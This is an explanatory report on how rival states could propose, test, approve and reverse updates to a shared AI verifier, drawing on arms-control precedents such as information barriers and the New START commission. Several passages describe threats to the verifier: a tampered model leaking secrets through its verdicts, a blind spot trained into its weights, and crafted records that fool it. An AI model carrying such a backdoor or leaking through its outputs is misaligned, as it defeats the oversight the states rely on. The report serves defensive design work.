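# Change control for updating and retraining an AI verifier governed jointly by rival states

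## What a shared AI verifier is and why each update reopens the question of trust

A shared AI verifier is an AI system that two or more states run together to check whether each of them keeps an agreement. Its users are governments that distrust one another: the officials who decide whether to stay in the agreement, the agencies that follow up suspicious cases, and the security services that must let the system read their own state's secrets. Change control is the rules for who may propose, test, approve, install and reverse a change to such a system. No states are known to have operated a shared AI verifier, so the evidence on how to update one comes from related fields, mainly arms control, software security, regulated software and machine-learning research.

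States might want a shared AI verifier because proving compliance means revealing information, which governments tend to believe makes them less secure. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, treat this trade-off between transparency and security as the central political obstacle to some agreements about AI. One scheme they describe would put narrow-purpose checking hardware in data centres and add a "mutually verified" data centre that all sides have inspected and that can compute on private data without revealing it. They judge that states could not verify rules about data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort.

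In a simple case, states A and B agree to declare every large AI workload and keep those workloads within certain limits. Each state files records listing the number of chips used, the hours they ran, the site and the purpose. The two states share a language model in a sealed facility that neither may enter alone. The model reads one record at a time and returns either "compliant" or "flag". If it returns "flag", people open an inquiry. Neither state ever sees the other's records.

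### Weights, hashes and the baseline

A language model turns input text into output text through a very long chain of arithmetic. The numbers that govern this arithmetic are called weights, and a capable model has billions of them. Training sets the weights. Software shows the model an example, measures how far its answer is from the desired one, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works, usually on a smaller and narrower set of examples. For A and B, these might be a few thousand old workload records labeled with the correct verdict.

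Nobody writes a rule such as "flag any run that used more chips than declared" into a model's weights. If the model follows such a rule, the rule is spread across a great many numbers, and an engineer will not find it by reading them. People therefore judge a model mostly by testing it, and a test result applies only to the weights that were tested.

To identify that set, engineers use a hash, a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file. One common formula, SHA-256, gives 256 bits whatever the size of the file. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash. A and B can each compute the hash of their own copy and compare the results over the telephone. If the hashes match, the files are for all practical purposes identical. A mismatch shows that the files differ, but not by how much or whether the difference matters.

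The baseline is the exact version of the weights, code, settings and dependencies (outside software the system needs to run) that all parties have accepted, and it is identified by its hashes. In the example, the baseline includes the model's weights, the program that feeds records to the model, the written instruction that tells the model what to look for, and the score above which it answers "flag".

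### What an update undoes

Arms-control specialists distinguish two kinds of confidence in a measuring device used near secrets. Authentication is the inspecting side's confidence that the device is genuine. Certification is the inspected side's confidence that it leaks no secrets. These goals conflict because inspectors would like to take the device home and open it after use, while the hosts would rather it never left the building once it has been near their secrets.

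In the simplest arrangement, each state needs only one of the two assurances. But as Harack and colleagues point out, some agreements require every state to prove its own compliance and check the others' at the same time. A and B are in that position. Each state needs to know that the verifier will catch the other's violations and will not reveal the state's own secrets. That makes four separate judgements about the same baseline.

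Now suppose that B's engineers find a bug. When a record gives the chip count on two lines, the verifier reads only the first, so it flags harmless runs. B proposes a ten-line fix. A has to check whether the fixed verifier still catches everything it caught before, and whether the new lines behave unexpectedly on a record format that only B uses. B worries too, because A's engineers will want to test the new version inside the facility, and each visit gives them a chance to alter something or carry something out. If A had written the patch, B would have to worry about the patch itself.

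The hash has changed, but it would also have changed if B had replaced the whole program, so the two states can't use it to tell whether the update was harmless. The test reports and approvals they built up over years describe a file that is no longer installed. How far those records still apply depends on an argument that the change was small and harmless, and the party making that argument is often the one that A or B trusts least.

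A routine upgrade can reopen a leak. A verifier that gives one of two answers reveals at most one bit about each record, provided that it keeps nothing in memory from one record to the next. Software for running language models often stores intermediate results to speed up later requests. If an upgrade switched this feature on, a tampered model might be able to collect information from one record and reveal it through its verdicts on later ones. A 256-bit encryption key would take as few as 256 verdicts, but the model would have to flag about half of all records, which would attract notice. If it flagged one in a hundred, each verdict could carry only about 0.08 bits and the key would take about 3,200 records, which may not be many for a busy verifier.

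Refusing all updates does not solve the problem either, because the monitored AI systems keep improving and the verifier falls behind them in capability.

### The changes that A and B will face

Updates differ a good deal in how much of the baseline they disturb. The table runs roughly from the least disruptive to the most.

| Change | What it alters in the shared verifier | What the other state has to worry about |
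|---|---|---|
| Code patch | Some lines in the program around the model | The fix treats one side's records differently |
| Library upgrade | Outside software that runs the model | Borderline verdicts shift, or data stay in memory |
| New threshold or instruction | The score that triggers a flag, or the text telling the model what to look for | Violations that used to be caught now pass |
| Adapter | A small set of added weights; the original weights stay fixed | New learned behaviour that nobody can read line by line |
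| Full retraining | Potentially every weight | Earlier test results no longer apply |
| New hardware | The chips, with their drivers and built-in keys | Physical inspection starts over, perhaps with a new supplier |

The ranking reflects how much A and B have to re-examine, which is a poor guide to how much harm a change could do. Suppose the verifier gives each record a suspicion score between 0 and 1 and flags anything above 0.5. It would catch an undeclared training run that scores 0.7, but raising the threshold to 0.9 would let the run pass without changing any weights. Both states can easily read a new threshold and argue about it, however, whereas an adapter may consist of millions of numbers that a reader can't interpret. An adapter also creates a new reason for suspicion, because someone has to supply the examples it learns from, and those might teach the model a blind spot, a class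 of cases that it wrongly passes.

### How far governments have got

The closest a government has come to proposing a shared AI verifier was on 23 September 2025, when President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The 1972 treaty bans biological weapons but has no agreed way to check that its members comply. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, read the speech as a real shift, because the United States had refused to support a verification plan in 2001, and noted that Russia quickly called the new idea "brilliant".

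The proposal came with little detail or follow-up. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by a writer who has attended the treaty's meetings for 29 years, reports that less than two minutes of the 58-minute speech were on the subject and that no fact sheet or working paper appeared in the months that followed. The United States did hold a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025. Its flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), lists "What exactly is AI?" as the first discussion question. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary for arms control, told the audience that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures" and could also help with simpler tasks, such as filling in states' annual declarations.

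One speaker, a scientific adviser from the Energy Department, came close to the question of updates. The adviser closed by asking about the life cycle of AI, since new tools will keep arriving and somebody has to keep them reliable and trustworthy. When a representative of a non-governmental organisation asked how to keep confidence in AI-assisted verification from eroding, the speakers sidestepped the question.

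The proposal has made little visible progress in 2026. A working group of the treaty's members has been negotiating ways to strengthen the convention, including on compliance and verification. CBW Events (2026), which reports on the talks, recorded that on the eve of the group's August session the only working paper submitted was from Iran, on attacks against medical and biological facilities. The session ended on 21 August with a short procedural report and a longer draft still under revision, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The group has a December deadline, and NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) counted five negotiating days left before the group reports to a review conference in 2027.

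Outside government, Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* goes into more detail than the officials did. It raises the question of who would operate and oversee the system, under what rules and with what representation, and it expects states to reject "black box" judgements of their compliance. It proposes that the AI produce leads for human analysts, that the state concerned have a right of written reply, and that the system start with a voluntary one-year pilot on public information.

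Two of its details matter for updates. Of the 113 states that filed declarations, 74 kept them restricted, so a model trained on the public ones would learn most about the most open states, and each retraining on public data could repeat that bias. The pilot would also publish policy summaries without the code or the model. That may be enough for a pilot, but without code or a model to hash, member states could not tell whether the system had changed from one year to the next.

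The United States and China have begun to talk about AI directly. According to a White House fact sheet, the two would set up a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents, though it was unclear which incidents would count (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the agenda included exchanging practices for testing advanced models before release, ways of keeping human judgement in command, and the warning channel (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He did not say whether the channel was working yet (VOA, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026).

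Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to the Chinese account, promised more cooperation on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* (2026) found no major breakthrough. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from China's state media, reports that Xi called for joint work against AI safety risks and for lasting human control. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this.

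The dialogue reportedly covers testing practice and incident alerts, but not verification or a shared verifier. The testing part is still somewhat relevant, because two states that cannot agree on how to test a model are unlikely to agree that a new version is safe to install.

### Models as trusted third parties

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a capable model as a trusted third party for computations on private data. In a classic example, two millionaires want to know who is richer without either revealing their wealth. Cryptography can solve that problem, but it offers no workable method when the inputs are long, messy documents. Under the proposal, the participants agree on the model, the prompt, limits on the input (such as two whole numbers of fixed size) and limits on the output (such as only the word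 "first" or "second"). The model must be stateless, meaning that it retains nothing from the data it sees, and the participants need a way to check that the agreed model and prompt are the ones in use.

This is very nearly the verifier that A and B share, including the two permitted answers. Shumailov and colleagues also sketch the sealed facility. They imagine a model built into a chip, which the parties X-ray and compare with its blueprints. The memory empties when the power goes off, and a metal cage around the hardware blocks radio signals. They acknowledge that all the required properties are only partly achievable so far, and that the guarantees rest on judgement about the model, whereas cryptography would offer proof.

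Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, have since built a prototype. It runs language models inside a trusted execution environment, a walled-off part of a processor that other software cannot read or alter. Remote attestation lets an outsider check what is running there. The outsider sends a fresh random number, the nonce. The hardware computes a hash of the code and returns

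σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce),

a signature made with a secret key that never leaves the chip. The outsider then uses the matching public key to check the signature against the hash that the parties expect. A correct answer shows that genuine hardware is running the expected code, and the nonce rules out a recording of an old answer.

The prototype requires everyone, including A and B, to trust the manufacturer of the chip, and Duddu and He give Intel and Nvidia as examples. A state may well refuse if the manufacturer is based in its rival's country, and the question would come up again with every change of hardware. Part of the prototype's protection against leaks comes from training the model to resist attempts to make it repeat private inputs, so some of what B would need to certify is in the weights. Retraining the verifier to catch more violations could weaken that protection even if the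 hardware stayed the same.

Neither design lists a procedure for later changes among the things the parties must settle. Shumailov and colleagues assume that someone has vetted the model by the time it goes into service, and they want monitoring that can shut it down if its integrity fails. They also want the model to be unable to alter itself, but this does not stop people from replacing it. Attestation proves that the model matches the expected hash, but does not settle who chooses the expected hash after an update. The US proposal of 2025 has no rules for changes. None of the three provides a full procedure for changes, covering who proposes a change, who tests it, who must sign it and how to reverse it.

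### Four positions on updates

There are broadly four ways to fill that gap:

- Freeze the verifier: once the parties have certified a baseline, nobody changes it while it is in service.
- Approve each change jointly: a board of all the parties must agree before a new baseline replaces the old one.
- Authorise some changes in advance: the parties settle beforehand which kinds of change, within which limits, may go in without a fresh negotiation.
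- Let each side rebuild the verifier: a change counts as genuine only if every state can produce the same files for itself from the same ingredients and arrive at the same hashes.

Some of these approaches are borrowed from other fields. Joint approval is modelled on arms-control bodies that judge inspection equipment, advance authorisation comes from regulated software, and independent rebuilding comes from software security. Their advocates mostly had in mind devices and programs whose workings an expert can read. It is uncertain how well the arguments for any of the four apply to a file of several billion weights, shared by two governments that each suspect the other of tampering with it.

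## The case for freezing the verifier once it is certified

Certifying a shared verifier would be slow and expensive, and the simplest way to protect that investment is to freeze the certified baseline for as long as it is in service. A and B would take the system apart together, test it and argue over it, perhaps for a year or more. After that, they would only have to establish that the machine in the sealed facility is still the one they certified, mostly by comparing hashes and checking for broken seals.

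A freeze also limits when an attacker can act. Someone who wants the verifier to overlook B's violations has to tamper with it before certification, while both states' engineers are examining everything. If the rules allow updates, each one gives the attacker another chance, and the attacker can wait for a routine one that is likely to get less scrutiny, such as a library upgrade in a busy month.

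A freeze also lets test results accumulate. If A and B draw n sample violations at random and the verifier catches all of them, they can be about 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 3/n of violations of that sort. Three thousand tests a year for five years, without a miss, would bring that limit down to 1 in 5,000, as long as the weights and settings stayed the same throughout.

### Information barriers

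The best-developed precedent comes from attempts to check nuclear warheads before dismantling them. Inspectors want to confirm that the object in a sealed container is a real warhead. They could do so from its gamma radiation, but a detailed measurement would also reveal the weapon's design. An information barrier is a device that measures the object, processes the data internally and shows only a yes or a no, usually as a green or red light.

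Such a device is hard for an inspector to authenticate. Alexander Glaser, who works on nuclear verification at Princeton, explained in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that a host that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can design "a machine that always gives you a green light".

Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, reviewed about thirty years of work on such barriers and found none that had satisfied both sides. They attributed this to distrust of the electronics. Most of the designs used fairly complex hardware or software, and one ran on a version of Windows XP.

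Their own barrier uses an Apple IIe home computer and its 6502 processor. The chip has 4,237 transistors, while a modern processor has billions, so there is very little room to hide anything in it. It was designed in the 1970s, when a saboteur could hardly have planted a flaw aimed at an inspection device that nobody had yet imagined. Hobbyists have since mapped and rebuilt the chip transistor by transistor, so an inspector has something to compare a sample with.

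The device counts gamma rays, sorts them by energy into 256 channels and merges these into twelve broad bands. It then compares the counts with a template, a reference measurement from an item that both sides accept as genuine:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ, summed over the twelve bands,

where Mᵢ is the count measured in band i and Tᵢ is the template's count. A small total means that the two objects look alike, and the device passes anything below an agreed threshold. The whole program takes up about 4,000 bytes.

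Kütt and Glaser tested a measurement system built on a very primitive computer, using laboratory sources. Cobalt-60 represented the genuine warhead, and the same cobalt with a weak caesium-137 source added represented a fake. They took 150 measurements of each, lasting two to three minutes apiece, and the two sets of scores were clearly separate. The tests show that such a computer can do the measuring, but not that rival governments would trust it. The case for trust still rests on the computer's age and simplicity.

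Starting in 2007, Britain and Norway tried to build trust by designing a barrier together. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) explains that both parties have to share in the design because a coloured light is all they will ever see. Each country built one prototype from the design. Before a measurement, the inspector could ask the host to swap any module for an identical one and then examine the removed module. After the measurement, the inspector could still check everything except the module that had processed the data.

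The United Kingdom and Norway tested the barrier in June 2009 in a mock dismantlement, with Norway playing the nuclear power. The barrier worked, but the inspectors used equipment supplied by the host, and the exercise left out authenticating that equipment, the step on which a freeze most depends. The two countries' 2015 paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, describes authenticating equipment and then keeping it under guard as "elaborate and time-consuming", and still calls the barrier a research tool.

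Britain and Norway are allies, unlike A and B, so a closer parallel is the AVNG, a barrier for plutonium. Smith's *AVNG* reports that the United States paid for it and a Russian weapons laboratory built it, after both countries and the International Atomic Energy Agency had worked on the initial design. The device's three lights showed whether plutonium was present, whether there was more than 2 kilograms of it, and whether its isotope ratio was below a set limit. *AVNG system objectives and concept* records a demonstration to a US and Russian audience in the Russian city of Sarov in June 2009.

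### A freeze step by step

In 2012 three researchers at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, set out a procedure meant to satisfy host and inspector at the same time. The difficulty is that each wants to be the last to examine the device in private. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, get round it by building several identical copies and letting chance decide which one goes into service. Their version has one host and one inspector. A and B are each both, so the procedure needs some adapting:

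1. A and B design the system together and build ten identical machines. Either state may veto any part that it doesn't understand.
2. They test the complete package. Each state then computes the hashes of all the files on its own computers, and both write the same list into the agreement. This is the baseline.
3. Each state's security service examines the ten machines for ways to leak its secrets.
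4. Officials from both states throw dice in the same room. The dice choose one machine for service, three for A to take apart, three for B to take apart and three spares, which go into storage under both states' seals.
5. Each state ships its three machines home, dismantles them and compares them with the design. These machines have never read a real record, so they hold no secrets.
6. If nobody finds a discrepancy, the two states test the chosen machine together in the facility and seal it.
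7. Before each session, both check the seals and the hashes. If either check fails, they stop and bring in a spare.

The draw works mainly as a deterrent. Suppose B has secretly altered two of the ten machines. B succeeds only if the draw puts an altered machine into service and gives A three clean ones to dismantle, and the chance of that is about 13 per cent. The chance that A finds an altered machine is about 53 per cent. Altering only one machine cuts the risk of discovery to 30 per cent, but it also cuts the chance of success to 10 per cent. Altering more than two raises the risk of discovery and lowers the chance of success. These figures assume that A recognises an altered machine when it takes one apart.

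*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* applies the same reasoning to AI verification in general. A state that wants to cheat secretly will not do so if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds its expected gain. The defender needs to catch it only once. In practice B could blame a manufacturing fault, so A and B would do well to agree beforehand on the consequences of a discrepancy.

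Governments have accepted something like step 5. Under START, the 1991 treaty that cut the US and Soviet long-range nuclear arsenals, the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission added a rule that before the inspecting side first used its radiation detectors, it had to give the other side one of each item to buy or examine.

The procedure has weak points even for simple detectors. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues warn in an earlier paper, *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, that random selection moves the problem of authentication without solving it. A state that takes one machine apart at home learns about the machine in service only if neither has changed since the draw. A and B therefore depend heavily on the seals and on the rule that neither state may enter the facility alone. By 2012 MacArthur and his co-authors had added that the method could become cumbersome and expensive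 if taken to extremes, and that its practicalities were not well understood.

A tampered machine that computed its own hash could display the expected value, so the states would have to read the storage with a separate device simple enough for both to inspect. The old 6502 chip is simple but slow, running at about a million clock cycles a second. A model with eight billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 16 gigabytes. At one byte per cycle, reading the file would take more than four hours, and computing a hash takes many cycles per byte. A and B would probably need a faster chip, which would be harder to inspect.

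### From 4,000 bytes to billions of weights

The model's file is about four million times the size of Kütt and Glaser's program. Two engineers could read the program's 4,000 bytes of instructions together and agree on what each one does, but no team could do this for the model.

Geelhood (2001) drew up design rules for equipment that an inspector can authenticate. The software should be simple, do only what the task requires, and run on little or no operating system. The supplier should provide the source code, build instructions, copies of the compilers and an explanation of the algorithms. A and B could exchange the code and the compilers, although that wouldn't settle whether to trust the compilers. Neither could explain the algorithm in the weights. A language model that can judge workload records can usually also do many things the task doesn't require, such as write poetry.

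The Los Alamos procedure bars "black boxes", meaning any element that one party doesn't fully understand. Taken literally, this rule would rule out a language model at step 1, because neither state would fully understand it.

A and B could relax the rule and rely on testing, but then the lottery protects them less. Dismantling a machine shows whether it departs from the agreed design. If someone trained a blind spot into the model before certification, all ten machines contain it, all the hashes match, and the freeze preserves it for as long as the verifier is in service. The 3/n calculation doesn't help much either, because it covers only violations like those in the test pool, and a planted blind spot would presumably be triggered by something the testers hadn't thought of.

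The argument from age might partly carry over. A and B could start from a model whose weights were public, with known hashes, before either government thought of sharing a verifier. Anyone working on the model then would have had little reason to sabotage it with this treaty in mind. A and B would still have to trust its developer, and any fine-tuning on workload records would reintroduce the risk.

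The objects under inspection also differ. Plutonium will emit gamma rays of the same energies in fifty years, so a detector that works now should still be right then. But workload records describe a fast-changing industry, and the state under inspection writes them. Even a frozen barrier isn't entirely static, because each type of warhead needs its own template, and the acceptable difference from it depends on manufacturing tolerances and the weapon's age.

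Baker (2023) is more hopeful about the analogy, arguing in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking AI chips would be reduced to a scale that states have managed in nuclear arms control. That preparation includes developing a secure way to inspect hardware without exposing its users' secrets. This supports the parts of the freeze that concern machines and seals, though *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists tamper-proof enclosures and small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure among the things still to develop. Freezing the weights is a different problem, on which nuclear history offers little guidance.

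### Bugs, security holes and ageing hardware

The most obvious objection to freezing the verifier is that engineers find faults after certification. This happened with the British and Norwegian barrier, a far simpler device than an AI verifier. In autumn 2012 the team measured plutonium samples at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, and afterwards modified the barrier to make its results more accurate. Freezing the version they took to Dounreay would have left the two countries with a less accurate barrier.

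Defenders of a freeze can answer that such trials belong before certification and that people can work around the remaining faults. For example, B could avoid the chip-count bug by putting the whole count on one line, without any change to the baseline.

This works when the verifier flags too much, because the state that suffers will complain. If it flags too little, a state that notices may keep quiet and exploit the gap. Once both states know about the gap, they could treat every record of the affected type as flagged, but people must investigate each flag, and their inquiries expose the information that the verifier was there to protect.

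Security holes are a smaller problem in the sealed facility because it has no network, and many patches close routes that an outsider would use over one. A state could still write a record that exploits a flaw in the program reading it, or that misleads the model into answering "compliant". Short records in a fixed format, with the memory cleared after each one, would remove much of the danger to the program but less of the danger to the model.

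A freeze may make the verifier easier to fool. If each state keeps a copy of the baseline at home for testing, it can also search that copy for wordings that fool the model, using better tools each year, and know that whatever it finds will work on the real verifier. A and B could lock all the copies away under joint seal, but they would then have to give up private testing.

Hardware also wears out, and manufacturers stop supporting it. Spares kept under joint seal delay the problem. Factories still make the 6502, but AI chips usually go out of production within a few years, and a replacement with a different chip has to be inspected again. The United States went through this when it replaced the radiation detectors it used under New START, its 2010 nuclear arms treaty with Russia. According to Sandia Lab News, the new set weighed 120 pounds, down from about 200, and needed less frequent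 calibration. Approval still required lengthy discussions and a 30-day Russian examination.

A freeze with an end date would meet some of these objections. A and B could certify a verifier for three years and use the third year to build and certify its successor, fixing all the known faults at once. The term might be decades for a warhead detector, but for a verifier that judges records of AI work it would probably be limited by how quickly the monitored systems outgrow the verifier. If that took a year, A and B would be certifying almost all the time.

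## The case for joint approval of every change

A and B would not have to certify a new verifier every year if a joint approval board, with members from both governments, could change the one they have.

The main argument for such a board is that agreements tend to outlive their first technical details. START and its successor, New START, were each in force for 15 years. Negotiators can fix a limit on warheads for that long, but they can't foresee which recorder a missile range will be using in the ninth year. Treaty amendments are too slow for such matters. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), the presidents signed New START on 8 April 2010, the US Senate approved it in December, and it took effect on 5 February 2011. That process took ten months even though both governments wanted the treaty, and A and B can't wait that long for a small bug fix.

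A board also treats the two states as equals. Neither would let its secrets into a verifier that the other could alter alone, so each would probably insist on a right to veto changes, whatever else the agreement contained.

### The Bilateral Consultative Commission

Amending New START itself meant ratifying it again, but its Protocol, a long technical document covering definitions, inspections, notifications and data exchanges, was easier to change. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, Article XV let the two countries agree on changes to the Protocol in a standing body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, as long as the changes did not affect "substantive rights or obligations". Either side could call a session, and the commission had to meet at least twice a year unless both agreed otherwise.

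The rule came from START, whose Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission was the model for the Bilateral Consultative Commission. *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (State Department Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, 2010) lists examples of issues the older commission had settled, such as how to confirm the dimensions of a missile's first stage, how to give notice of a rescheduled activity, and whether diplomats could meet inspectors on arrival. Any change affecting the substance of the treaty still had to go to the Senate.

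The new commission began with telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. The two countries had agreed to exchange some recordings, but each needed to be able to play the other's. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 1* (2012) required the side providing recordings to demonstrate its playback equipment, explain the formats and encoding, answer questions and hand over samples. A second agreement, signed the same day, fixed how much of each flight the recordings had to cover. In September 2012 a third let each side buy the other's playback device with its software, manuals and spare parts, and the American list included even the keyboard, the mouse and two cables.

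A fourth agreement covered equipment approval. An inspecting side that wanted to bring in a device for checking seals had to name the manufacturer and model. The other side then had 30 days to consent, or to refuse and explain why. If the inspectors later wanted a different model, they went through the same steps.

Four more agreements followed between 2014 and 2017. One set a three-centimetre tolerance for checking how a cover sat on a Trident missile. Another extended the period for discussing telemetry from the first 65 days of the year to the first 120. A 2017 agreement revised the list of US radiation detectors and barred any detector found to measure anything other than neutrons, which protected the inspected side's secrets. The last adjusted some reporting dates and then expired. All eight agreements took effect on the day the delegations signed them.

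The commission also had to decide every year how many launches the telemetry exchange would cover, up to the treaty's limit of five on each side. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* set the number at one per side every year from 2012 to 2019.

By February 2018 the commission had met 14 times without interruption. On 28 February 2014, while Russian troops were taking control of Crimea, the delegations in Geneva signed the agreement on missile covers and that year's telemetry decision. A body of officials with a narrow job and a regular timetable kept working through a serious crisis between its members.

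### How the commission stopped

The commission held its nineteenth and last session in Geneva in October 2021. The next was due to open in Cairo on 29 November 2022. The choice of city had become political, because Russia no longer regarded Switzerland as neutral after the Swiss joined the sanctions over Ukraine (Bloomberg 2022). *Russia Delays Meeting on New START* (Bugos 2022) reports that Russia called off the session the day before it was due to open. Moscow at first described this as a postponement. It later refused to set a new date, citing American rhetoric and actions over the war, the Arms Control Association reported.

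Russia formally suspended its participation in New START on 28 February 2023. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, President Putin would resume only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and Britain and France joined arms-control talks. The commission had no power over either matter, so improving its procedures could not have brought Russia back.

In March 2023 the United States proposed an emergency session and Russia rejected it. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) found Russia in breach of the duty to hold two sessions a year, but the finding did not bring the sessions about. Without a session the two sides made no decision on telemetry, so neither handed over any recordings. The United States withheld its own data in response to Russia's refusal to provide any.

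The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, more than four years after the last session. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) notes that Russia promised to respect the main limits as long as the United States did. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), quoted a source saying that the two countries had no dialogue on the subject. But *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from Russian state media, reports that Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks.

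The record supports joint approval as a way for rivals to make technical changes while both want the agreement, but it gives little reassurance about what happens when one of them stops wanting it.

### Which changes are technical

A and B could give their board the same power the commission had. The board would approve technical changes and send anything that affected substantive rights or obligations back to the two governments.

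The board could surely approve a patch that makes the verifier read records twice as fast and leaves every verdict unchanged. But suppose B has been splitting large workloads across two sites for two years, and the verifier has passed every one because it judges each site separately. A then proposes a retrained model that would flag the two halves as one workload. If it were adopted, B would have to change its conduct or face an inquiry, even though the text of the agreement had not changed.

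A would argue that the agreement always covered split workloads and that the old verifier simply missed them. B would argue that two years of "compliant" verdicts had shown what the agreement meant in practice. Both arguments are reasonable. B would also have a legal reason to be careful about signing. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a later agreement between the parties can count as evidence of how to interpret a treaty, so by accepting the retrained model, B might be accepting A's reading of the limit.

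A dispute of this kind arose under New START, which capped each side at 800 launchers and heavy bombers. The United States reported exactly 800, but it excluded some submarine launchers and B-52 bombers that it had converted so that they could no longer carry nuclear weapons. Russia rejected the exclusion and counted the United States as 101 over the limit, according to Sputnik's *The New START Treaty* (2026), also from Russian state media. Whether engineers have altered a launcher thoroughly enough is a technical question, but the answer determined whether the United States had met the treaty's limit.

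Unchanged verdicts are a poor test. The faster patch might store data between records and open a leak without changing any verdict in the tests. The board can compare verdicts only on the records it has, and a difference may first appear on a type of record that neither state has submitted yet. The fix for B's chip-count bug, on the other hand, does change verdicts, because the verifier stops flagging harmless runs, but it doesn't change either state's obligations.

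It would be better to ask whether a change would require either state to do something different, let it get away with something new, or reveal more about it when it behaves exactly as before. The chip-count fix does none of these if A's tests confirm that it removes only false flags. The model that joins up split workloads does at least one, and so does raising the flag threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. The three-centimetre tolerance for missile covers was also a numerical threshold, but it helped inspectors confirm that a cover was in its usual position and did not change how many warheads a missile could carry.

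Who applies the test also matters. In *"New START" and Missile Defense*, a critical essay, former State Department official Ford (2010) pointed out that the commission's own powers were set out in the Protocol, which the commission could change. It could therefore redefine its authority without going back to the Senate. A and B could prevent this by putting the sorting rule in the agreement itself, where the board cannot change it, and by treating a change as substantive whenever they disagree about it.

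A parliament may disagree when officials call a change technical. Under New START, the US administration had to brief the Senate before and after each session of the commission, according to NTI's *New START Has Expired. Congress's Oversight Tools Shouldn't*. In 1997, American and Russian officials reached agreements on missile defence in the Standing Consultative Commission of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In 2000, according to *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, the Russian parliament refused to let a different treaty, START II, enter into force until the US ratified those agreements, and START II never took effect.

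### A procedure for the board

The commission's agreements provide parts of a procedure, though none of them covered a language model. The version below takes its 30-day deadline and its rules on demonstrations from those agreements. The other figures are illustrative.

1. **Change request.** B submits the exact change, the reason for it, the hashes of the affected files before and after, and a prediction of which kinds of record will get a different verdict.
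2. **Sorting.** One officer from each state classes the change as technical or substantive. A substantive change needs the approval of both governments before the board can adopt it.
3. **Evidence package.** B hands over everything A needs to repeat B's tests. For a patch this means source code and build instructions. For retraining it also means the training examples, the training settings and the results of B's own tests, including the bad ones.
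4. **Tests by each side.** A has 30 days to test the new version at home, using sample records that B has never seen. If B knew the samples, it could prepare a version that passed them and failed elsewhere. A then either consents to a trial or refuses and gives its reasons.
5. **Trial beside the old version.** For 60 days both versions read every real record in the sealed facility, but only the old version's verdicts count.
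6. **Decision.** Both states must approve. If they don't, the default rule in the agreement applies.
7. **Signature and installation.** The facility's hardware accepts the new baseline only if it carries a quorum signature, a cryptographic approval that needs both states' keys.
8. **Rollback.** The old baseline stays in the facility under both states' seals. For the first 90 days either state can order a return to it.

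During the trial, a second verdict could double what each record leaks, so the facility should release only the old version's verdicts, plus the total number of disagreements at the end. By the 3/n calculation, agreement on all of 3,000 records would suggest that the versions differ on fewer than 1 in 1,000 records of the same sort. If there were many disagreements, A and B would have to choose between opening some of the records and leaving the disagreements unexplained.

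The quorum signature can work as follows. A holds a secret number a, B holds a secret number b, and the hardware stores a single public key,

P = (a + b)G,

where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure in which it is easy to calculate P from a + b but infeasible to work backwards. To approve a baseline whose hash is m, the states pick fresh random numbers r_A and r_B, combine them into R = (r_A + r_B)G and compute e = Hash(R, P, m). A supplies z_A = r_A + e·a and B supplies z_B = r_B + e·b. The hardware installs the baseline only if

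(z_A + z_B)G = R + eP.

Neither state can produce the right total alone, and neither reveals its secret number. Practical schemes add steps to stop either state from choosing its numbers after seeing the other's. The signature proves that both states approved this exact file, but not that they were right to approve it.

With three or more members, the agreement also has to set how many must sign each change. If all must sign, any one can block a change. If two of three are enough, two allies can install a version that the third regards as a weapon against itself, and the third would probably leave the agreement.

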